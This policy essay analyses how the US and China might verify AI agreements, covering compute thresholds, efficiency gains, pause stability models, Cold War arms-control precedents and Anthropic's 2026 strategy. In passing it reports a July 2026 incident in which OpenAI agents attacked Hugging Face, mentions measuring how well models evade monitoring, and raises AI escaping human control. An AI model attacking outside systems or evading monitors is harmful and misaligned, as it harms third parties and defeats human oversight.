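Inspectors inside companies would matter most if an agreement covered research methods as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers submit their training code so that inspectors can look for forbidden new methods. Many companies already scan model use for banned activities and could easily add AI research to the list, but proving to an outsider that the scanning covers everything would be much harder.

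AI companies are beginning to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, that it plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This is useful practice, but it would not satisfy Beijing, which has no reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company. No known agreement would let American or Chinese inspectors into the other country's AI companies.

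Fujimoto and Benz point out that none of these checks measures how dangerous an AI model is. Nuclear inspectors could measure neutrons and compare the result with a standard that both sides accepted. No equivalent measurement exists for the danger of an AI model, so an agreement has to limit something inspectors can measure, usually the number of operations in training.

### A limit that loses its value

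The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction. A US–China council would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban is strict by today's standards, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit by the paper's figures.

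Some arithmetic shows what inspectors would have to do under each limit. Assume that a training run lasts 100 days and that an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and needs one kilowatt of power, including cooling.

| Limit on one training run | Where it appears | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | California's AI safety law | about 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
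| 10²⁵ operations | The European Union's AI Act | about 2,900 | 2.9 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues' ban | about 290 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²² operations | Scher and colleagues' monitoring | about 3 | 3 kilowatts |

Satellites could find a site for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but probably not a site for any of the other runs. The draft treaty therefore depends on finding nearly every AI chip and moving it to a monitored building. About 290 chips would be enough to break the treaty's ban, and more than ten thousand times that number have no named owner today.

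Better methods also let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose two governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations because they think a model trained at that scale would be dangerous. At that rate, methods would be 6 × 6 = 36 times as efficient after two years. A developer could then build the same model with 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, without breaking the ban. A run exactly at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations when the governments signed.

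The site needed for the forbidden model would also shrink, from about 29,000 chips and 29 megawatts at first to less than 10 megawatts after eight months, and to about 800 chips and 0.8 megawatts after two years. To keep the same model out of reach, the governments would have to cut the limit to a sixth of its level every year, and each cut would make violations harder to find.

This may overstate the problem, because some improvements work only in very large runs and a cheater may not know the newest methods. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods, which would slow the decline but require inspectors to monitor what scientists work on. Another difficulty is that thresholds in existing laws may rise, while a limit meant to prevent a particular danger would have to fall over time. Ansari reports that some experts want the European Union to raise its threshold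 from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ so that the rules keep applying only to the leading models.

New figures from Anthropic suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations already misses some highly capable models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most.

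backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important basis for AI research. A company at the frontier needs far more chips for experiments and customers than for any single training run, so inspectors could hardly overlook it. The greater danger is a hidden group that copies methods somebody else has already worked out, because it can skip most of the experiments.

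OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits on pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to solve problems. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but objects that loss does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability.

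Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well those models can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. That would track the danger more closely than any count of operations. But outsiders would have to see the models and the company's internal work, the kind of access rival governments have most reason to refuse.

### How much warning an agreement needs

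No inspection catches every violation, so governments needed a standard for adequate verification. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, proposed that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The United States easily met this standard with the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it might not detect a secret AI project in time.

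*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a US–China pause in which the follower starts six months behind the leader. Both countries stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips, so compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would have sixteen times as much compute as at the start and would need only 5.7 months, although the gap between the two countries would not have changed.

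With less time to respond, inspectors have to work faster. If their chance of finding a secret project is the same each month, it must be about 17% to give them a 90% chance of finding the project within a year, and about 32% to do so within six months. More intensive monitoring costs more, and at some point it costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, this happens when the time to respond falls below 6.89 months.

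| Gan's example | The pause can hold until |
|---|---|
| Main case | month 18.9 |
| Both countries also carry out verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

The AI Futures Project's scenario Plan A, which prompted the paper, has a five-year pause, nearly twice as long as the best of these cases. Closer rivals would have even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

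The exact months mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and many of the other numbers for illustration. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a pause would give both sides more time if it also limited the production of new chips. Gan's monitoring costs include only resources, not the secrets that inspections expose. If Coe and Vaynman are right, those secrets could matter more than the money, and a real pause might become unstable sooner than the model predicts.

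### Preparing before there is a treaty

Baker (2023) reaches the most hopeful conclusion in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, arguing that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be about as hard as those that nuclear negotiators solved. In both fields, inspectors have to watch companies as well as governments, protect secrets, track dual-use items across a whole country, and deal with well-funded opponents. The preparation would consist of developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to.

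Baker assumed that AI development would use thousands of specialised chips. This was reasonable in 2023, but gains in efficiency have since weakened the assumption. Baker also thought governments would accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because they did not treat AI's dangers as a priority. That obstacle has shrunk, as presidents were discussing those dangers by late 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is less optimistic. It warns that AI may soon be able to design its own successors. Anthropic says it would like to be able to pause, and would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it considers even detection, a lower standard than verification, much harder than in earlier arms control. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the essay argues.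 The equipment has many other uses, and a developer who secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The essay cites the INF Treaty as proof that rivals can build a verification system, but adds that this took decades and "we don't have that long".

The comparison with silos holds for a single training run but less well for the industry behind it, since a country cannot easily hide the large data centres that make it a leader in AI. The point about time is only half right. The United States set up its INF inspection agency in January 1988, and the first inspectors started work that July. Moscow took much longer to become willing to admit them, and that change came largely with Gorbachev. Panda and McKeon likewise find that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. That should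 worry anyone who hopes for a quick technical solution, but it also means that inspections could begin soon after a government changed its mind, if the methods were ready.

For this reason they advise doing the technical work now and assembling the technical advisers who would be needed, even if an agreement looks unlikely. They also warn against planning for the worst case. They call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". For AI, negotiators would have to define when a training run begins and whether ten runs that build on one another count as one.

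The Cold War offers two good examples of such preparation. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Reagan administration did not trust the available methods for measuring them and refused to seek ratification. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 let each country try its own instruments at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force two years later with new inspection rules. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing a worldwide network for detecting explosions, which the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests now uses. Daley recommends the same approach for AI, but in short cycles.

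Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) brought Chinese and Western authors together in November to study how the United States and China could check each other's AI safety commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* divides the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says that all need more research and testing. China has never signed a treaty with the United States that limits its nuclear weapons, so the two countries have no practice of inspecting each other to build on. But China does admit international inspectors to its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

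Daley describes a possible first agreement in which each country would declare its large training runs in advance and let them be monitored, without accepting any limits. It would give both sides warning while development continued, and a missed violation would do them less harm than under a pause. It would appeal mainly to governments that expect any lead to be short, because a country that thinks it is about to win the race would have little reason to declare its next large training run.

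## Anthropic's 2026 proposal to keep a lead over China and negotiate with it

Anthropic wants the United States to build a large lead over China in AI and to negotiate with China about AI's dangers. The company argues that talks will go better if the United States is clearly ahead. The Cold War record only partly supports this argument. The superpowers set up a hotline and banned atmospheric nuclear tests while the United States was far ahead, but Washington obtained limits on weapons only when it was willing to give up some of its own strength in return.

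### Four texts from May to November

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from 14 May, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and its best AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, China is only a few months behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese AI experts and expects them to be most productive if the American lead is large. This is mainly because it thinks a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, while a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. The paper does not name an agreement that Washington should seek, or anything it should offer in return.

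Most of the paper is about how to get the lead. Anthropic says Chinese companies make up for their shortage of chips by smuggling them, renting them in foreign data centres (US law covers the sale of chips but not remote access), and training their models on the output of American models. Anthropic wants Washington to stop all three.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but the coalition could "contain and outcompete" any regimes that stay outside. The essay proposes no negotiations with China. 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* reports an interview that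 month in which he said that a pause in AI development would work only if geopolitical adversaries agreed to it and others could check their compliance. He thought people should at least try, but he did not expect China to act responsibly.

The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing, which means slowing improvements in AI enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping them. Amodei set out three steps:

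1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

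Amodei wrote that the third step, pacing worldwide, "will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same essay, he called for continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines to make them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports the further condition that the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei also concedes that a US–China limit both sides can verify may not be achievable, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

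In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates the third step more bluntly, saying that the United States should coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he welcomes the incident channel that the two governments had since agreed on. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

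Anthropic's wish for a lead over China hardly changed between May and September 2026, but what it wanted to discuss with China did. In May, it wanted experts to discuss shared risks. By September, Amodei wanted governments to coordinate on how fast AI should improve, which would require much more of China.

### Who brings in the Cold War

Neither the May paper nor the June essay cites Cold War arms control. The June essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, but only to say that AI will reshape geopolitics at least as much. Anthropic draws on that arms control history most clearly in "When AI builds itself", which refers to the INF Treaty.

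The charge that Anthropic wants a new Cold War comes from its critics. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, ABC News reported. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an "AI Cold War" and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Anthropic has not claimed that the Baruch Plan, SALT or the Western technology embargo supports its strategy, but all three are good tests of it.

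### The time that a lead can buy

The best argument for a lead is that it lets the leader slow down. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, while China keeps its pace. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so it lasts L ÷ (1 − s) months. A six-month lead lasts 12 months at half speed and 24 months at three-quarter speed. American companies would then take 12 months to do six months' work, or 24 months to do 18 months' work. They gain six months either way, because the extra time a country can gain by slowing down alone equals its lead.

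Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would allow the United States to take that time without China slowing down. With a lead of about seven months, it would need China to slow down too. In November, Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Even two 90-day waits would use up six months of a seven-month lead if China did not wait too.

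Slowing down might reduce the American lead by less than expected. If Chinese companies keep up largely by copying American models, as Anthropic says, then slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. The United States could run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and this advantage should matter more as AI improves. But the argument depends on the export controls holding, and it is weaker if China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

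The United States also cannot use the same lead both to gain time by slowing down and as leverage in talks with China. If it slows down, it will soon be negotiating as a near equal, which is when Anthropic expects talks to be least productive.

A lead also doesn't make companies careful. The United States was ahead in July 2026, when agents belonging to the American company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies race mainly against each other, and a larger lead over China would not relieve the pressure of that race. Amodei's first two steps address that pressure and would be useful whatever China does.

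### An offer from a monopoly

In 1946 the United States led every other country in a decisive technology because it alone had atomic bombs. On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every stage of dangerous atomic work, from mining onwards, and would send inspectors into all countries. The Security Council's permanent members could not veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones, but only after the controls were working.

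Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and then discuss controls. Ten of the commission's twelve members approved the American plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet opposition then blocked the plan.

The order mattered because the two countries were so unequal. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own bomb project and opened its territory while the United States still had bombs. Even after the last American bomb was gone, only American scientists would have known from experience how to build one. Moscow had good reason to see this as a way to make its inferiority permanent. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, while the commission was meeting.

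The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave Washington less leverage than it expected. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, soon after Hiroshima, and the American lead made him hurry. He still blockaded West Berlin in 1948, although American planners had hoped the bomb would discourage such moves. Anthropic similarly expects an overwhelming lead in AI to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression".

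The Baruch Plan's failure is limited evidence against Anthropic's proposal. Stalin would probably have refused any plan that brought foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, so a fairer offer might have failed too. The United States also had fewer than ten bombs in mid-1946, hardly enough to threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. The failure shows that a lead isn't sufficient for an agreement, but not that a smaller lead would have produced one.

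The Cold War precedent does suggest that the United States should avoid offering terms a rival cannot accept. Amodei's coalition is formally open to China, as Baruch's authority was to the Soviet Union, but joining would require China, among other things, to give up AI-powered repression. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, as Anthropic stresses, and would see this condition as a demand to change how it governs. Washington therefore needs a separate offer for China if it stays outside the coalition.

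### China as the weaker nuclear power

China's record on nuclear weapons is a more direct test, because China has long been the weaker nuclear power. In 2020, the first Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. Fu Cong, the Chinese official in charge of arms control, answered that China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. The United States had more than ten times as many warheads as China at the time. In August 2025, when President Trump again proposed talks among the three countries, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to expect China to join.

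American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023. China suspended further talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. By then, according to American estimates, China's arsenal had grown to about 600 warheads and was still growing.

China has strategic reasons for this position as well as pride. It has relied on uncertainty about where its missiles are, and a country with few weapons loses more than a country with many if inspectors or data exchanges reveal their locations. It also sees no reason to freeze a balance in which it is far behind. Similarly, if China told American inspectors where its scarce AI chips were and how it used them, it would expose the weakness that Washington most wants to exploit.

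China did sign one agreement while it was behind, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. It had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the treaty favoured the United States, which had more test data. But the treaty applied the same rule to everyone, and China finished a last series of tests before it signed. Neither country has ratified the treaty. This suggests that China can accept an agreement while it is behind if the rules are the same for everyone and it already has what it considers the essentials. It would be much harder to persuade China to accept a limit on AI before it had reached that point.

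### Strength that the United States gave up

Anthropic's strategy has encouraging precedents. The Nixon administration argued that building Safeguard, an American missile defense system, would strengthen its hand in the SALT talks. Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. It gave Moscow a reason to bargain, and in 1972 the United States, which had planned twelve sites, accepted a limit of two in return for the same limit on the Soviet Union.

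The INF Treaty is an even closer match for a policy of building strength and negotiating at once. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe. In December 1979, NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. It returned in 1985, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

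Supporters of a firm stance have some grounds for citing this history, although Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 explains at least as much of the outcome as the missiles do. In both cases, the American programme had value in the negotiations because Washington was prepared to give it up. The 1979 decision made this explicit from the beginning. Amodei, however, wants to coordinate with China without relaxing export controls. If the United States will not trade the controls away, it is unclear what would persuade Beijing to cooperate.

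### The embargo against the Soviet bloc

The United States also restricted technology exports during the Cold War. In 1949 it and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep arms, nuclear materials and militarily useful machinery from Communist countries. Most NATO members and Japan took part. The committee was not based on a treaty, and all members had to consent to every exception to its lists. From 1952 to 1957 its members restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union.

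The history of détente does not neatly fit the idea that such controls prevent rivals from cooperating. If they did, the agreements should have come when the embargo was loose and stopped when it was tight.

| Date | Western controls and trade policy | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | The embargo is in force | Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 1972 | Washington licenses some advanced exports, including machines for grinding tiny ball bearings | SALT I |
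| 1974–75 | Congress ties normal tariffs to Jewish emigration, and Moscow cancels a 1972 trade agreement | The two leaders outline SALT II at Vladivostok, and talks continue |
| 1978–79 | President Carter blocks the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS | SALT II signed eleven months later |
| 1980 | The allies tighten the embargo after the invasion of Afghanistan | SALT II remains unratified |
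| 1987 | Washington pushes for stricter enforcement after a Japanese company sells the Soviet navy machines for quieter propellers | INF Treaty |

Soviet leaders resented the embargo and wanted American computers, as Artsimovich told his American colleagues in 1967, but they signed the treaties anyway because they had other reasons to want them. The invasion caused both the tighter embargo and the stalled treaty in 1980. Relaxing controls did not guarantee Soviet restraint. Critics later charged that the ball-bearing machines had helped the Soviet Union build more accurate missiles, though experts disagree about how much the machines contributed.

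The two governments agreed on the AI incident channel in September 2026 with U.S. chip controls still in force, which is useful evidence against the idea that Washington must lift the controls before Beijing will discuss anything. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on the safety of frontier AI would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Judging by the Cold War, it could include a hotline, a ban on some dangerous activity, or rules for incidents.

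But the comparison fails for limits on AI itself. CoCom made Soviet industry less efficient, yet the Soviet Union still built as many missiles as the United States, and SALT followed only after it had. American chip controls deny China the main input to the technology that the two sides would be negotiating about. Their declared purpose is to prevent the kind of equality on which SALT rested, so the situation resembles that of 1972 less the more they succeed.

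### Trading the controls for a deal

Two legal scholars, Salib and Simon Goldstein, would instead use this pressure to obtain an agreement that binds both countries. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), which they wrote together, argues that China will never accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual one. They see export controls as valuable mainly because Washington can relax them. They took a softer line in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025), which responded to an earlier post by Amodei by arguing that China's progress made collaboration the rational choice.

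A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether the controls can be bargained away. Suppose China would be 18 months behind in 2028 under tight controls and 10 months behind under looser ones. Suppose also that a pacing agreement would slow both countries equally, leaving the gap unchanged.

| American policy | If China refuses to pace | If China agrees to pace |
|---|---|---|
| Controls stay tight in either case | 18 months behind | 18 months behind |
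| Controls loosen only in return for an agreement | 18 months behind | 10 months behind |

Controls that stay tight whatever China does hurt it but give it no reason to sign an agreement, whereas signing would gain it eight months if the controls loosened in return.

Anthropic could reply that even the first policy offers China something. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing. If the gap would otherwise widen from 18 months to 24, an agreement that held it at 18 would leave China six months less far behind. China would also benefit from safer American AI. This is a fair reply, but the agreement would still require Beijing to accept staying behind, which resembles the terms Moscow refused in 1946.

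Anthropic's own evidence suggests that chips would be a powerful inducement. In its May paper, it quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic has also provided evidence for Salib's premise. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that the Chinese Communist Party was mobilising vast resources "to try to catch up and surpass us". A government with that ambition is unlikely to agree to stay behind.

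The strongest objection to trading away the export controls is that chips are hard to take back once delivered, while China could break a promise to slow down at any time. Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the controls under President Biden, told The Wire China that they "should not be up for negotiation". His objection applies much less to renting out chips than to selling them. If Chinese companies used American chips in monitored data centres outside China, Washington could watch what they did and cut them off if Beijing broke the agreement. Anthropic wants to end this kind of access altogether, but offering it in negotiations might be more useful, provided that the monitoring worked and Chinese companies could not take finished models with them before they were cut off.

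The Wire China reports that the controls have already become bargaining chips in trade negotiations under President Trump. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects a middle path. From Salib's point of view, trade bargaining is the worst use of the controls, because a control that Washington gives up for rare earths cannot also be exchanged for restraint in AI.

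### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

The strategy rests on the assumption that falling behind China would be a disaster. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. Having the best model is not enough to build drones, which also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government.

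He is right that Amodei's claim about military domination needs more support. The June essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, but swordsmen had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Anthropic's May paper is more specific. It points out that if a Chinese company had developed a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. A few months of such access could do real harm, because defenders would not yet have fixed the flaws. That is a good reason not to fall behind in cyber security, but a weaker reason to need a two-year lead in everything.

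The supposed contradiction is also less serious than Bauschard thinks. AI might obey its owner in one case and escape control in another, so a careful government would worry about both. Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk losing control of their AI, because they are less careful.

Bauschard's other warning, which China Books Review shares, is harder to answer. A huge American lead would tempt China to sabotage AI projects. Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, he adds that China might also move against Taiwan before the American advantage became permanent. The May paper unintentionally gives an example of how the lead looks from China. It quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote after the release of Mythos that China was "still sharpening our swords" while its rival had set up a Gatling gun. People who feel this way may negotiate, but they may also race to catch up, as Stalin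 did when only America had the atomic bomb.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames much of the danger on the belief that whoever first reaches human-level AI will win everything. That belief is closer to President Trump's view than to Anthropic's. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", while Anthropic's May paper rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a lasting contest. But if the contest lasts, the United States will need terms that China can accept for a long time.

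### Whether hostile language gets in the way

Amodei's descriptions of China may also make cooperation harder. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, argues that it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats. The writer concedes that the study was of the public, not the leaders who make the decisions.

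The Cold War suggests that leaders can ignore a good deal of verbal abuse. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and signed the INF Treaty with its leader less than five years later. The Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in November 1983 because American missiles had arrived, not because of the speech. China agreed to the AI incident channel less than two weeks after denouncing Amodei's essay.

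Public opinion matters more when a treaty needs approval, and a president would need 67 votes in the Senate to ratify one with China. Senator Jackson's attacks on SALT I worked because many Americans already distrusted the Soviet Union. Similarly, a company that tells Americans for years that China cannot be trusted may struggle to persuade them later that a particular agreement is safe. This effect is plausible, but a study of attitudes cannot measure how large it would be in a real ratification fight.

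### The answer from Beijing

China's official response in September was hostile to Anthropic, but less so to cooperating on AI and managing its risks. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that everyone should work together. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, complained that "certain nations" were using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). He also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. At a summit in New Delhi, Xi Jinping proposed a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries, Hsiao reports.

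Chinese officials thus treat safety and access to technology as one subject, whereas Amodei wants to discuss safety and withhold access. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the September dialogue begin with what counts as an urgent safety concern and with sharing research. Those topics would let both governments test whether pacing is possible without first settling the argument over chips. Neither government's published summary of the September agreement mentions pacing.

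Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, believes China would not pause. If he is right, the third step of Amodei's plan will fail, and the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows. President Trump went further in September, describing calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

Beijing has rejected the idea of slowing down, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that its refusal reflects the present rivalry more than a permanent position, and may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. There is a Soviet precedent for such a change. Kosygin told the Americans in 1967 that missile defence was moral, and five years later his government signed a treaty restricting it.

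Singer's argument poses a problem for a strategy that depends on a large lead. If Chinese models are 12 to 24 months behind, Chinese companies will probably see the most alarming behaviour in their models 12 to 24 months after American companies do. A larger lead could therefore delay the point at which Beijing has its own reasons to slow down. Washington could shorten the delay by showing Chinese experts what has gone wrong in American models, though this would be somewhat embarrassing and might reveal how those models work.
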